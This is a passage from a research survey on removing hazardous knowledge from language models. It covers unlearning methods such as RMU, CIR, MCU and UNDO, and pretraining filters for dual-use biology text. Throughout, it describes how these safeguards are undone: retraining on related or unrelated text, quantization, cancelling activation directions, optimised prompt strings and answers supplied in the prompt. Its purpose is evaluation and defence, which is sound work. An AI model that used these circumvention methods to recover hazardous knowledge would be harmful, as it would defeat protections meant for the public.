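Studies like this take a lot of work for each model. Lee and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 1 that any researcher could compute without further model training. It compares the unlearned model with two others. In their tests, these were TOFU's retain model and a full model that had learned all the invented authors.

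The researcher starts by running a question about a forgotten author through the retain model, and copies its activations at one layer into the full model just before the answer. If the full model held relevant knowledge at that layer, the copied activations lack it, and the log-probability of the right answer falls. Call the fall at layer l Δ_ret(l). The researcher then repeats this with activations from the unlearned model, which gives Δ_unl(l). If unlearning removed the knowledge at that layer, the two falls should be about the same size. If the knowledge is still there, the full model can read it from the copied activations, and Δ_unl(l) is close to zero. The unlearning depth score, or UDS, is a weighted average over the layers K at which Δ_ret(l) is above 0.05:

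$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta_{\text{ret}}(l)\,\cdot\,\text{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{\Delta_{\text{unl}}(l)}{\Delta_{\text{ret}}(l)},0,1\right)}{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta_{\text{ret}}(l)}$$

The clip keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. Suppose two layers matter, and copying from the retain model lowers the log-probability by 2.0 at the earlier layer and 1.0 at the later one. Copying from the unlearned model lowers it by 0.2 and 1.0 at the same layers. The ratios are 0.1 and 1, and the score is (0.2 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0), or 0.4. Someone who tested only the later layer would wrongly conclude that the fact was completely gone, which is an easy mistake to make when unlearning only blocks the fact near the output.

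Lee and colleagues repeated Dorna and colleagues' test of how well a measure separates models trained on the forgotten authors from models that were not. UDS correctly ranked a random pair, one model of each kind, 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.7% for TOFU's truth ratio. The two measures differed more in robustness, which Lee and colleagues tested by storing 150 unlearned models at lower precision or briefly retraining them on the forgotten material. UDS stayed fairly stable, scoring 0.932 out of 1, while the truth ratio scored 0.379. They also applied UDS to models trained without half of the forgotten authors, and the scores fell between 0.455 and 0.496.

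UDS would be much harder to use on WMDP because it needs a retain model, which for knowledge acquired in pretraining means pretraining a second model without the hazardous text. Copying RMU's random vector into the full model may also spoil the answer as thoroughly as a real lack of knowledge would, in which case the score would indicate deep removal when there is only a trigger. It would be sensible to cancel any such shift first and recompute the score.

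### Methods that may remove more

None of the 23 models is a clear example of complete removal. In the test of six Llama 3 models, the method that stood out was IDK-AP, which trains a model to say that it doesn't know the answers to hazardous questions while preserving its other answers. Removing the main direction of change restored only 19% of the biology accuracy that IDK-AP had taken away, compared with 57% for RMU and 64% for NPO (although the NPO model wrote gibberish with or without this intervention). But IDK-AP also badly damaged the model's general performance, leaving it with a score of 47.3% on MMLU, compared with 62.5% for the RMU model. And its resistance to one kind of reversal may only mean that IDK-AP hides knowledge in a way this intervention does not undo.

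Two other models in that test, made with gradient ascent plus a retain term and with a variant of NPO, showed no confirmed recovery under the same intervention. But one got about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would get, and the other wrote incoherent text on any subject. Because both models were so damaged, the lack of recovery is weak evidence that particular facts are gone.

Other researchers try to change the stored knowledge itself. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PISCES, which splits neurons' output vectors into more interpretable parts, finds the parts connected with a concept, and removes them from the weights. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it reduced accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7%. It was only modestly better than earlier methods at forgetting, but it improved the preservation of other knowledge by up to 31% and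 resistance to recovery by up to 38%. The targets were general concepts, however, and hazardous subjects may be harder to separate from related harmless science.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) starts from the view that ordinary training methods only deactivate a capability. It tries to focus the unlearning updates on the unwanted facts by keeping out representations that the model shares with unrelated text. This addresses the "John" problem, but checking whether the facts are gone would still require a test like the ones Shone and Dunlap ran.

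### When hiding may be enough

A company that keeps its weights private can still benefit from a method that only hides knowledge, because its users can only write prompts, not restore neurons or cancel a direction in the activations. If the method makes hazardous text disrupt the model's processing, it may resist those prompts better than a refusal does. Someone who talks a model out of refusing normally gets a fluent answer, but may get nonsense if the processing is disrupted.

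RMU's developers had roughly this situation in mind, mainly the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a model through its service and can then apply unlearning again before anyone uses the result. They acknowledged in their 2024 paper that people with access to the weights could get around the method. The later findings undermine the idea that RMU removes knowledge, but they don't show that it fails in the setting it was designed for.

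Even there, prompts can sometimes get around unlearning. The Microsoft study of TOFU recovered parts of supposedly forgotten answers through questions alone, and a trigger that responds to the subject of a text might miss a question in unfamiliar wording. The trigger may also block legitimate questions. A hospital microbiologist who asks about a dangerous virus may get the same blank lines as an attacker, whereas a refusal would at least explain what had happened.

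If unlearning amounts to recognising a subject and spoiling the answer, a company could do the same with a separate filter. It could update the filter without retraining the model and show users a clear message. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between these two approaches, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's activations only when they show signs of harmful content. A filter outside the model is easier to inspect, but a trigger in the weights is copied along with the model. That would matter most for open-weight models, though their users can also look for the trigger and disable it.

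## Facts that return after further training

Training an open-weight model further takes less skill than restoring neurons or cancelling a direction in its activations, and it often brings back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. This is weak evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because the new training may have taught it the same facts again. The number of training steps can show which happened only if a model that never had the knowledge is available for comparison.

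### Training on some facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish recovering unlearned facts from learning new ones. It starts with a list of unrelated facts, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing the first date doesn't help anyone guess the second. The researchers split the list at random into two parts, T and V, and unlearn both. They then train the unlearned model on T alone and test it on V.

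If unlearning erased the dates, training the model on a fact about Juan Carlos cannot restore the date of Pac-Man. But if the model still holds the dates and has only learned to avoid giving them, training on T should weaken that avoidance in general, and the model should give the answers in V again.

The underlying definition concerns questions that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The fact is gone only if

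$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the answer. If the organisation had started in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would look the same, apart from chance differences between training runs. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as an estimate.

They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts. The first was twentieth-century events and their years. The second came from MMLU, with subjects grouped so that T and V covered different fields. The third was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, which left only 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. The fourth paired random names with random birth years. In each set, T had 628 facts and V had 157.

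The three unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers presented as true. Deeb and Roger applied these methods to facts written as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They limited each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

### How much came back

The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original, after both have trained on T:

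$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after training on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after training on }T}$$

For all three methods, the rate was at least 88% on the events, the MMLU facts and the WMDP facts, all of which the model had learned in pretraining. Before the retraining, RMU and gradient ascent had clearly lowered accuracy, and training on wrong answers had lowered it less. Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the method's developers had released, and most of its lost accuracy returned too.

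The 88% recovery rate is the model's accuracy after further training as a share of the original model's accuracy. Both accuracies include the 25% expected from guessing, so the rate slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scores 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%, so the model has regained about four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

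The result was different for random birthdays, which the model could not have learned in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, retraining on T did not recover most of the birth years in V. An early version of the paper reported the opposite. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the result changed when they replaced the duplicates.

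The test could have missed birthdays the model still stored, but another experiment makes this less likely. Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half must still have held the information. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 32%, and retraining the model on other birthdays raised it to 92%. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays, so ordinary unlearning may have removed the ones that did not return.

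This result supports the concern that TOFU makes unlearning look more reliable than it is, but it comes from a single dataset, as Roger notes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*.

A method can pass the test without removing the facts. If it hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering the facts in T might not uncover those in V. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* also considers a model that shows its knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model also resisted fine-tuning, it could pass with all its knowledge intact. The test also needs separate facts, so it would be hard to apply to a skill such as programming.

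### Why unrelated facts help

Training on the date of a coronation can help a model recover the date of a video game. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute this to unlearning damaging what different facts have in common. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by weakening the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of following "is" with an answer. The weight change they calculated for unlearning the Paris fact also worked against "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Training on the Spanish fact would repair what the two facts share, which would also bring back "Paris".

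Sondej and Yang tested this idea with 50 unlearning runs. In each run, they noted when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. What the model had unlearned by then stayed unlearned after later retraining, while most of what it unlearned afterwards came back. Deeb and Roger had allowed much more damage. But under the 0.1% limit, none of the older methods that Sondej and Yang tried lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

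Their own method, CIR, tries to leave the common parts alone. The weight change for a layer is a product of two lists of numbers, the activations a coming into the layer and the error signal g coming back from the output. CIR finds the directions v that are common across many texts and removes them before multiplying:

$$\Delta W\propto g_{\perp}a_{\perp}^{\top},\qquad a_{\perp}=a-\sum_i (a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

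It treats g in the same way. On a test modelled on Deeb and Roger's, CIR lowered accuracy lastingly by more than 30 times as much as the best earlier method. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier method had little lasting effect. Accuracy could fall by only about 40 points before reaching chance, so that effect must have been little more than one point at most.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, developed the idea further. They ranked directions in the activations by how much the activations vary along them, and found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the greatest variation. Retraining then reverses these first, often by more than 90%. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is about

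$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T_r the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If a direction has one hundredth of the variance, reversing the same share takes 100 times as many steps. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the unlearning loss.

The table shows Xiao and colleagues' results with Llama 3.1 8B on the test designed by Deeb and Roger. In each pair of figures, the first is accuracy after unlearning and the second is accuracy after retraining on other facts. "MLP breaking" is Sondej and Yang's unlearning objective, which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions.

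| Facts | Original model | RMU | MLP breaking + CIR | MLP breaking + CIR + MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (WMDP) | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 32.7%, then 39.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

With the best combination, accuracy stayed close to guessing on biology and only a few points above it on the other two subjects. General ability declined only slightly, with MMLU accuracy falling from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%, whereas RMU lowered it to between 45.5% and 56.8%. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding only MCU to RMU hardly helped on cybersecurity.

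This is a large advance on the methods of 2024, but the evidence is narrow. Sondej and Yang selected only 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions, and Xiao and colleagues filtered theirs in the same way, so a gap of a few points may be chance. Judging by the formula above, longer retraining might also undo some of the protection. Xiao and colleagues argue that some would remain even then, because the training signals along minor directions tend to cancel out. They did not test persistent questioning or storing the model at lower precision.

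Another approach edits the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) describes a method that removes features linked to a concept from the embeddings and also edits later layers. After retraining, a Llama model edited this way had an accuracy of 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods. The retraining used paragraphs about the concept itself, so some of the recovery may have been new learning, and the figures are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

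### When a ruined model recovers

Unlearning can also appear to have destroyed a model when most of its knowledge is intact. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Xu, Yue and colleagues applied 100 unlearning requests in sequence to the model Yi-6B. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Brief training on the forget set then restored accuracy to 80.0% and 65.0%, respectively.

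The recovery on the forget set could be new learning, since the model had just trained on that material. The recovery on the retain set is harder to explain that way, because the retraining did not include it.

With training steps six times as large, both scores fell to almost zero and stayed below 3% after retraining. Before retraining, the two cases were hard to tell apart by accuracy alone, but the activations had moved about 12 times as far from their original position in the model that did not recover.

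Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it can be reversed and whether it severely damages the rest of the model. Developers want irreversible forgetting without severe damage, but this never occurred in the main experiments. Retraining on a tenth of the data meant to be forgotten restored performance.

One possible exception is a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 51.4% on the retain set. Training on unrelated data then raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. But the method did substantial damage to retain-set accuracy, which fell 14 points, and this experiment did not try retraining on any of the forgotten material, which had been very effective at restoring facts elsewhere.

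### Recovery that nobody intends

A company that adapts an unlearned model for customer service may restore some of the removed knowledge by accident. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had removed.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also compared methods and found RMU much more robust. The figures below show how well models performed on the forgotten material after various changes. Lower numbers mean less recovery.

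| Change to the unlearned model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training on school mathematics | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Training to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Training to judge the sentiment of film reviews | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Training on the forgotten subject | 0.79 | 0.69 |

For NPO, harmless training in logic restored as much knowledge as deliberate training on the forgotten subject. RMU held up better against harmless training and worse against deliberate training. The conflict with the ten-example result may come from differences in models or settings, to which RMU is sensitive. Either way, a developer who has tested only one kind of further training cannot assume the result holds for another.

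The 4-bit row concerns quantization, which stores weights at lower precision and can round away the small changes made by unlearning. People routinely use it to fit open-weight models into the memory of ordinary computers. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If the weights in one part of a model run from −0.16 to 0.14, those values are 0.02 apart. Unlearning might then move a weight from 0.0412 to 0.0437, but both round to 0.04, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.0012 apart, and the change would remain after rounding.

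Quantization restored much less knowledge than retraining did in this comparison. It also did not restore the models that Xu and colleagues had severely damaged, presumably because their weights had changed by much more than a rounding step.

Some newer methods aim to prevent removed facts from returning by accident. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage after ordinary unlearning. It reports less recovery in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after both harmless instruction training and deliberate retraining.

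Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied accidental recovery in two-layer networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each network learned to recognise a few combinations of inputs, which stood for concepts. After the team erased one concept with gradient ascent, further training on only the other concepts restored it in 46% of runs. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path the erasure had taken, which fits Sondej and Yang's explanation better than it fits random drift.

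A new network never recovered the concept in this way if it had learned by imitating an older one, using only examples of the other concepts.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a remedy for relearning. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. In a second set of experiments, they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division. In each case, they also trained a model from scratch without the unwanted material for comparison.

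The experiment began with an idealised form of unlearning. The bilingual model learned to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. But when both models then trained on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since all three had nearly the same outputs before this training, the faster relearning must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's original weights.

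A real developer has no English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialised student of the same size to match the teacher's predictions on unlabelled pretraining text. The student minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k p_{\text{teacher}}(k\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(k\mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(k\mid x)}\right]$$

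where k runs over the possible next tokens after text x. The loss is zero when the two sets of predictions agree. Knowledge that the teacher holds but never shows has no effect on its predictions, so the student has little chance to pick it up.

The resulting students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and some came close to the model trained from scratch on filtered data. The result depends on how good the teacher is. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones. A teacher trained to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively. The RMU teacher's student was also less robust than the other teacher's.

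Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and gains a little noise. Distillation from the undamaged teacher then continues until the student regains 95% of its performance on wanted material, or has trained on all the pretraining text once. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer. The amount of noise, β, matters much less.

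To measure the benefit, the team placed each model on a scale:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

P is the model's performance on the unwanted material after an attempt to retrain it. A robustness score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that the model resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation spent. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the computation needed to train that model. This figure counts training steps, so it leaves out the computation used to run the teacher at each distillation step. Two earlier methods designed to resist relearning did much worse under the longest retraining.

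The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model, and tested it on WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods made a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. The team suspects the model received too little repair, because the distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but these experiments don't show whether a full-scale run would match a large model that had never seen the material.

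### Is this data filtering by another name?

An unlearned teacher predicts most text normally but probably produces something close to noise on the forbidden subject, so in effect it filters what the student learns. Critics have therefore asked why a developer should not instead train a classifier to recognise forbidden text, skip those passages, and distil or pretrain on the rest.

Lee and colleagues answer that filtering requires labels for all of the pretraining data, whereas their unlearning step needed labelled examples for less than 0.01% of it, and the distillation text needed no labels. Critics reply that the same few examples could train a classifier to label the rest automatically. This seems right, and it means that unlearning saves little human labour compared with filtering. The narrower question that remains is whether those examples are better used to train a classifier or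 to produce an unlearned teacher.

One argument for distilling from an unlearned teacher rather than filtering the training data is that harmful abilities may come from combinations of texts that each look harmless. A document classifier could miss these, while someone who questions a trained model might notice the ability and unlearn it. The developer can also revise the teacher before distillation, whereas the effects of filtering become clear only after training. Roger lists filtering among the promising ways to keep information out of the weights, but argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that the filter has to work the first time in a large training run, because experiments on smaller models are an imperfect guide.

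The opposing argument is that testing the teacher is less informative than it appears. Ordinary unlearning is shallow, so a teacher may refuse dangerous questions but still predict dangerous documents well, and the student will then learn from those predictions. The developer would have to check the teacher's predictions on the relevant pretraining text, which is about as much work as checking whether a classifier recognises that text.

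Whether UNDO is worth using also depends on the developer's existing plans. If a company already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, unlearning the large one first adds little computation. If not, it is hard to justify using half the computation of retraining for only part of the protection. Even then, a light version of UNDO that used perhaps a tenth of the computation could test whether a teacher is worth copying before a full run.

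## Biology text left out of pretraining

A developer can use labelled examples of forbidden text to build a filter, then pretrain a new model on the text that passes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with text on dual-use biology, meaning biology that can help with both medicine and weapons. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, which differed only in their training data.

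Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, in a final stage called annealing, had a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer text. The team repeated or substituted other documents for the removed ones to keep the total the same for every model. One run took about five days on 128 graphics processors.

Studies of unlearning on WMDP, a benchmark of proxy questions about hazardous subjects, lacked a model trained without the hazardous text for comparison. A filtered model comes close, but the filter missed some of the hazardous text and also removed a great deal of harmless text.

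### A keyword list and a classifier

The pipeline starts with a blocklist of keywords. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept only terms that appeared often enough in these papers compared with ordinary biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, some as broad as "bioinformatics". The pipeline flags any document that contains at least two of them, and about 92% of the pretraining documents pass without further checks.

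A classifier then checks the flagged documents. It is a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples of hazardous papers, ordinary biology papers and general text. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other formats. The classifier estimates the probability that each part of a document is hazardous, and the filter removes the whole document if any part exceeds 0.0105, or just over 1%.

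The main experiments used two versions of the filter. The strong filter dropped every flagged document without using the classifier, removing 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%.

Using both stages throughout would have added 0.83% to the training computation, including building the filter. The added computation depends mostly on the amount of text, so for a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, the increase would be closer to 0.08%. These percentages apply only if the developer has not yet trained the model, because applying a new filter to a finished model means pretraining it again.

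### How much harmless text goes too

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 hazardous documents. A filter with 98% recall removes 980 of them and misses 20. If those 980 are 44% of everything it removes, it removes about 2,227 documents, of which about 1,247 are harmless.

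Precision also depends on how common hazardous text is. If π is the share of documents that are hazardous, r the recall and f the share of harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

About 36% of the documents in the test set were hazardous, far more than on the web. The team did not measure precision on the real pretraining data because that would have required labelling a large sample, but another of their filters allows a rough estimate. That filter used both stages with a threshold of 0.5 and removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If 0.94% is the true share of hazardous text, only about 3.8 million of the 34.5 million documents that the strong filter removed were hazardous, a precision of 11%.

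The classifier also made odd mistakes. Random samples of what the weak filter removed in annealing include a page about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. It also removed a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring, perhaps because the classifier had trained only on English. A model can lose a few such pages without much harm, since the web has many others on basketball and oil. Losing medical papers is more serious, and the samples include one on the causes of Crohn's disease and another on hepatitis B.

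Better classifiers should help, but a classifier that scores well on test documents can still filter pretraining data poorly. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six methods at Anthropic for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best on their test documents was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to check text already flagged by a smaller, fine-tuned classifier. A model trained on data filtered this way knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data, and the small classifier worked better alone. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web text.

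### Scores with and without the text

WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the answer options, and each still got at least half right. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly.

The team therefore used two stricter tests. The first leaves out those 405 questions. The second hides the answer options from the model and checks which one it gives the highest probability, after adjusting for length. This second test excludes questions that make no sense without options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

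| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

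With the options hidden, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. General ability hardly changed. Removing biology text does not easily explain the weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA. That gain may be chance, and so may the other small differences.

When the answer options were shown, the filtered models still scored about ten points above chance. They may have kept some knowledge, or the stricter test may still contain shortcuts. Shortcuts seem to matter, since the strongly filtered model still got 49% of the 405 excluded questions right, compared with 73% for the unfiltered model. The size of that drop also suggests that some shortcuts require a little knowledge of biology, such as a sense of which answer sounds like something a virologist would write.

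Some of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap tested did better without the answer letters. The filtered models did better when the options were shown and scored at chance without them, as we would expect if they lacked the facts and relied on test-taking tricks.

The filter might also have removed multiple-choice exercises and left the models unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained only about two points on hazardous biology, so the gap between them remained.

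### Circuit breaking

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This is a safeguard that developers add after pretraining, and earlier benchmarking had found it the hardest of its kind to undo. Like RMU, it disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, but it only pushes them away from their original direction, not towards a chosen vector. If h(t) is the activation vector at token t and h₀(t) the same vector in the original model, a simplified form of the loss is

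$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\max\left(0,\frac{h(t)\cdot h_0(t)}{\lVert h(t)\rVert\,\lVert h_0(t)\rVert}\right)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The fraction is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The second term is the same as in RMU. The team trained small sets of added weights at six layers. In a second version, they added latent adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist.

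Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well as long as nobody changed the model's weights. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the answer options were shown, and filtering did slightly better when they were hidden. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt included 16 solved examples, while filtering did better on average against prompts that began with a string of characters optimised to draw out correct answers.

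A developer with a finished model could therefore use circuit breaking to get similar protection at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, as long as the weights stay private.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

The results were very different once the team trained the models further on WMDP's biology forget set, which consists of 24,453 papers. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of it as the models with circuit breaking. Other safeguards in the literature had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The team stopped at 10,000 steps, so that figure does not mark the point at which the filter's protection ran out.

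Since a model may learn the answers from these papers, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text is a better test of what it already knew. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. It did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, which is probably the study's best evidence that they lacked the knowledge. The result also means that a company could adapt a filtered model for its own use without accidentally restoring the knowledge.

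The team also tried altering the models' activations directly. This attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models when the answer options were shown but failed when they were hidden, so it may have relied on a general trick for multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack and to solved examples in the prompt.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also found filtering harder to undo than unlearning. A model that had unlearned its target knowledge with RMU returned to the unfiltered model's loss within 50 steps of training on the forgotten material (13 million tokens), while a strictly filtered model needed 350 steps (92 million tokens).

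Even so, O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle. Someone who can run 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to create. But that sum also paid for the questions, and the forget set consists of published papers, so collecting similar text might cost much less. Truly dangerous information could be harder to find, and the study did not test how much of it an attacker would need.

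### Using the removed text during training

A developer could use the hazardous documents the filter has identified to make the model resist learning the subject later. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with false biology and added the result to the annealing data. They tried one version with subtle errors and another with nearly nonsensical ones. Neither clearly improved on filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The team suspects that these documents familiarised the models with biological language, which made shortcuts easier to use on the tests.

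Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, which tends to ruin a finished model. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They measured how much training on medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about one billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and one with the extra steps needed 2.09 million. The model with the extra steps had almost unchanged loss on general text, but it did slightly worse on harmless biology questions than the model with filtering alone.

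Both figures are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it learns enough facts to answer specific questions. The models and the amounts of pretraining also differed. Saying that a filter "resists" a certain number of tokens therefore means little without specifying the test used.

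### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that was left out of its training data if that information appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 abstracts from the forget set to create questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool could supply the same information.

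Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text from any source. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving the right answer even when it was in the prompt. But no defence in the study withstood further training followed by a prompt containing the abstract. The training presumably undid the circuit breaking, leaving a model that lacked knowledge of the subject but could use what the prompt supplied.

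How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. The team points out that someone with a search tool could use it without the model. That is a fair reply if the attacker only needs a fact that anyone can look up and understand. It is less reassuring if the model can find scattered papers, connect them and explain them to a beginner. The test did not measure whether the model can do this, because each prompt already contained the passage with the answer.

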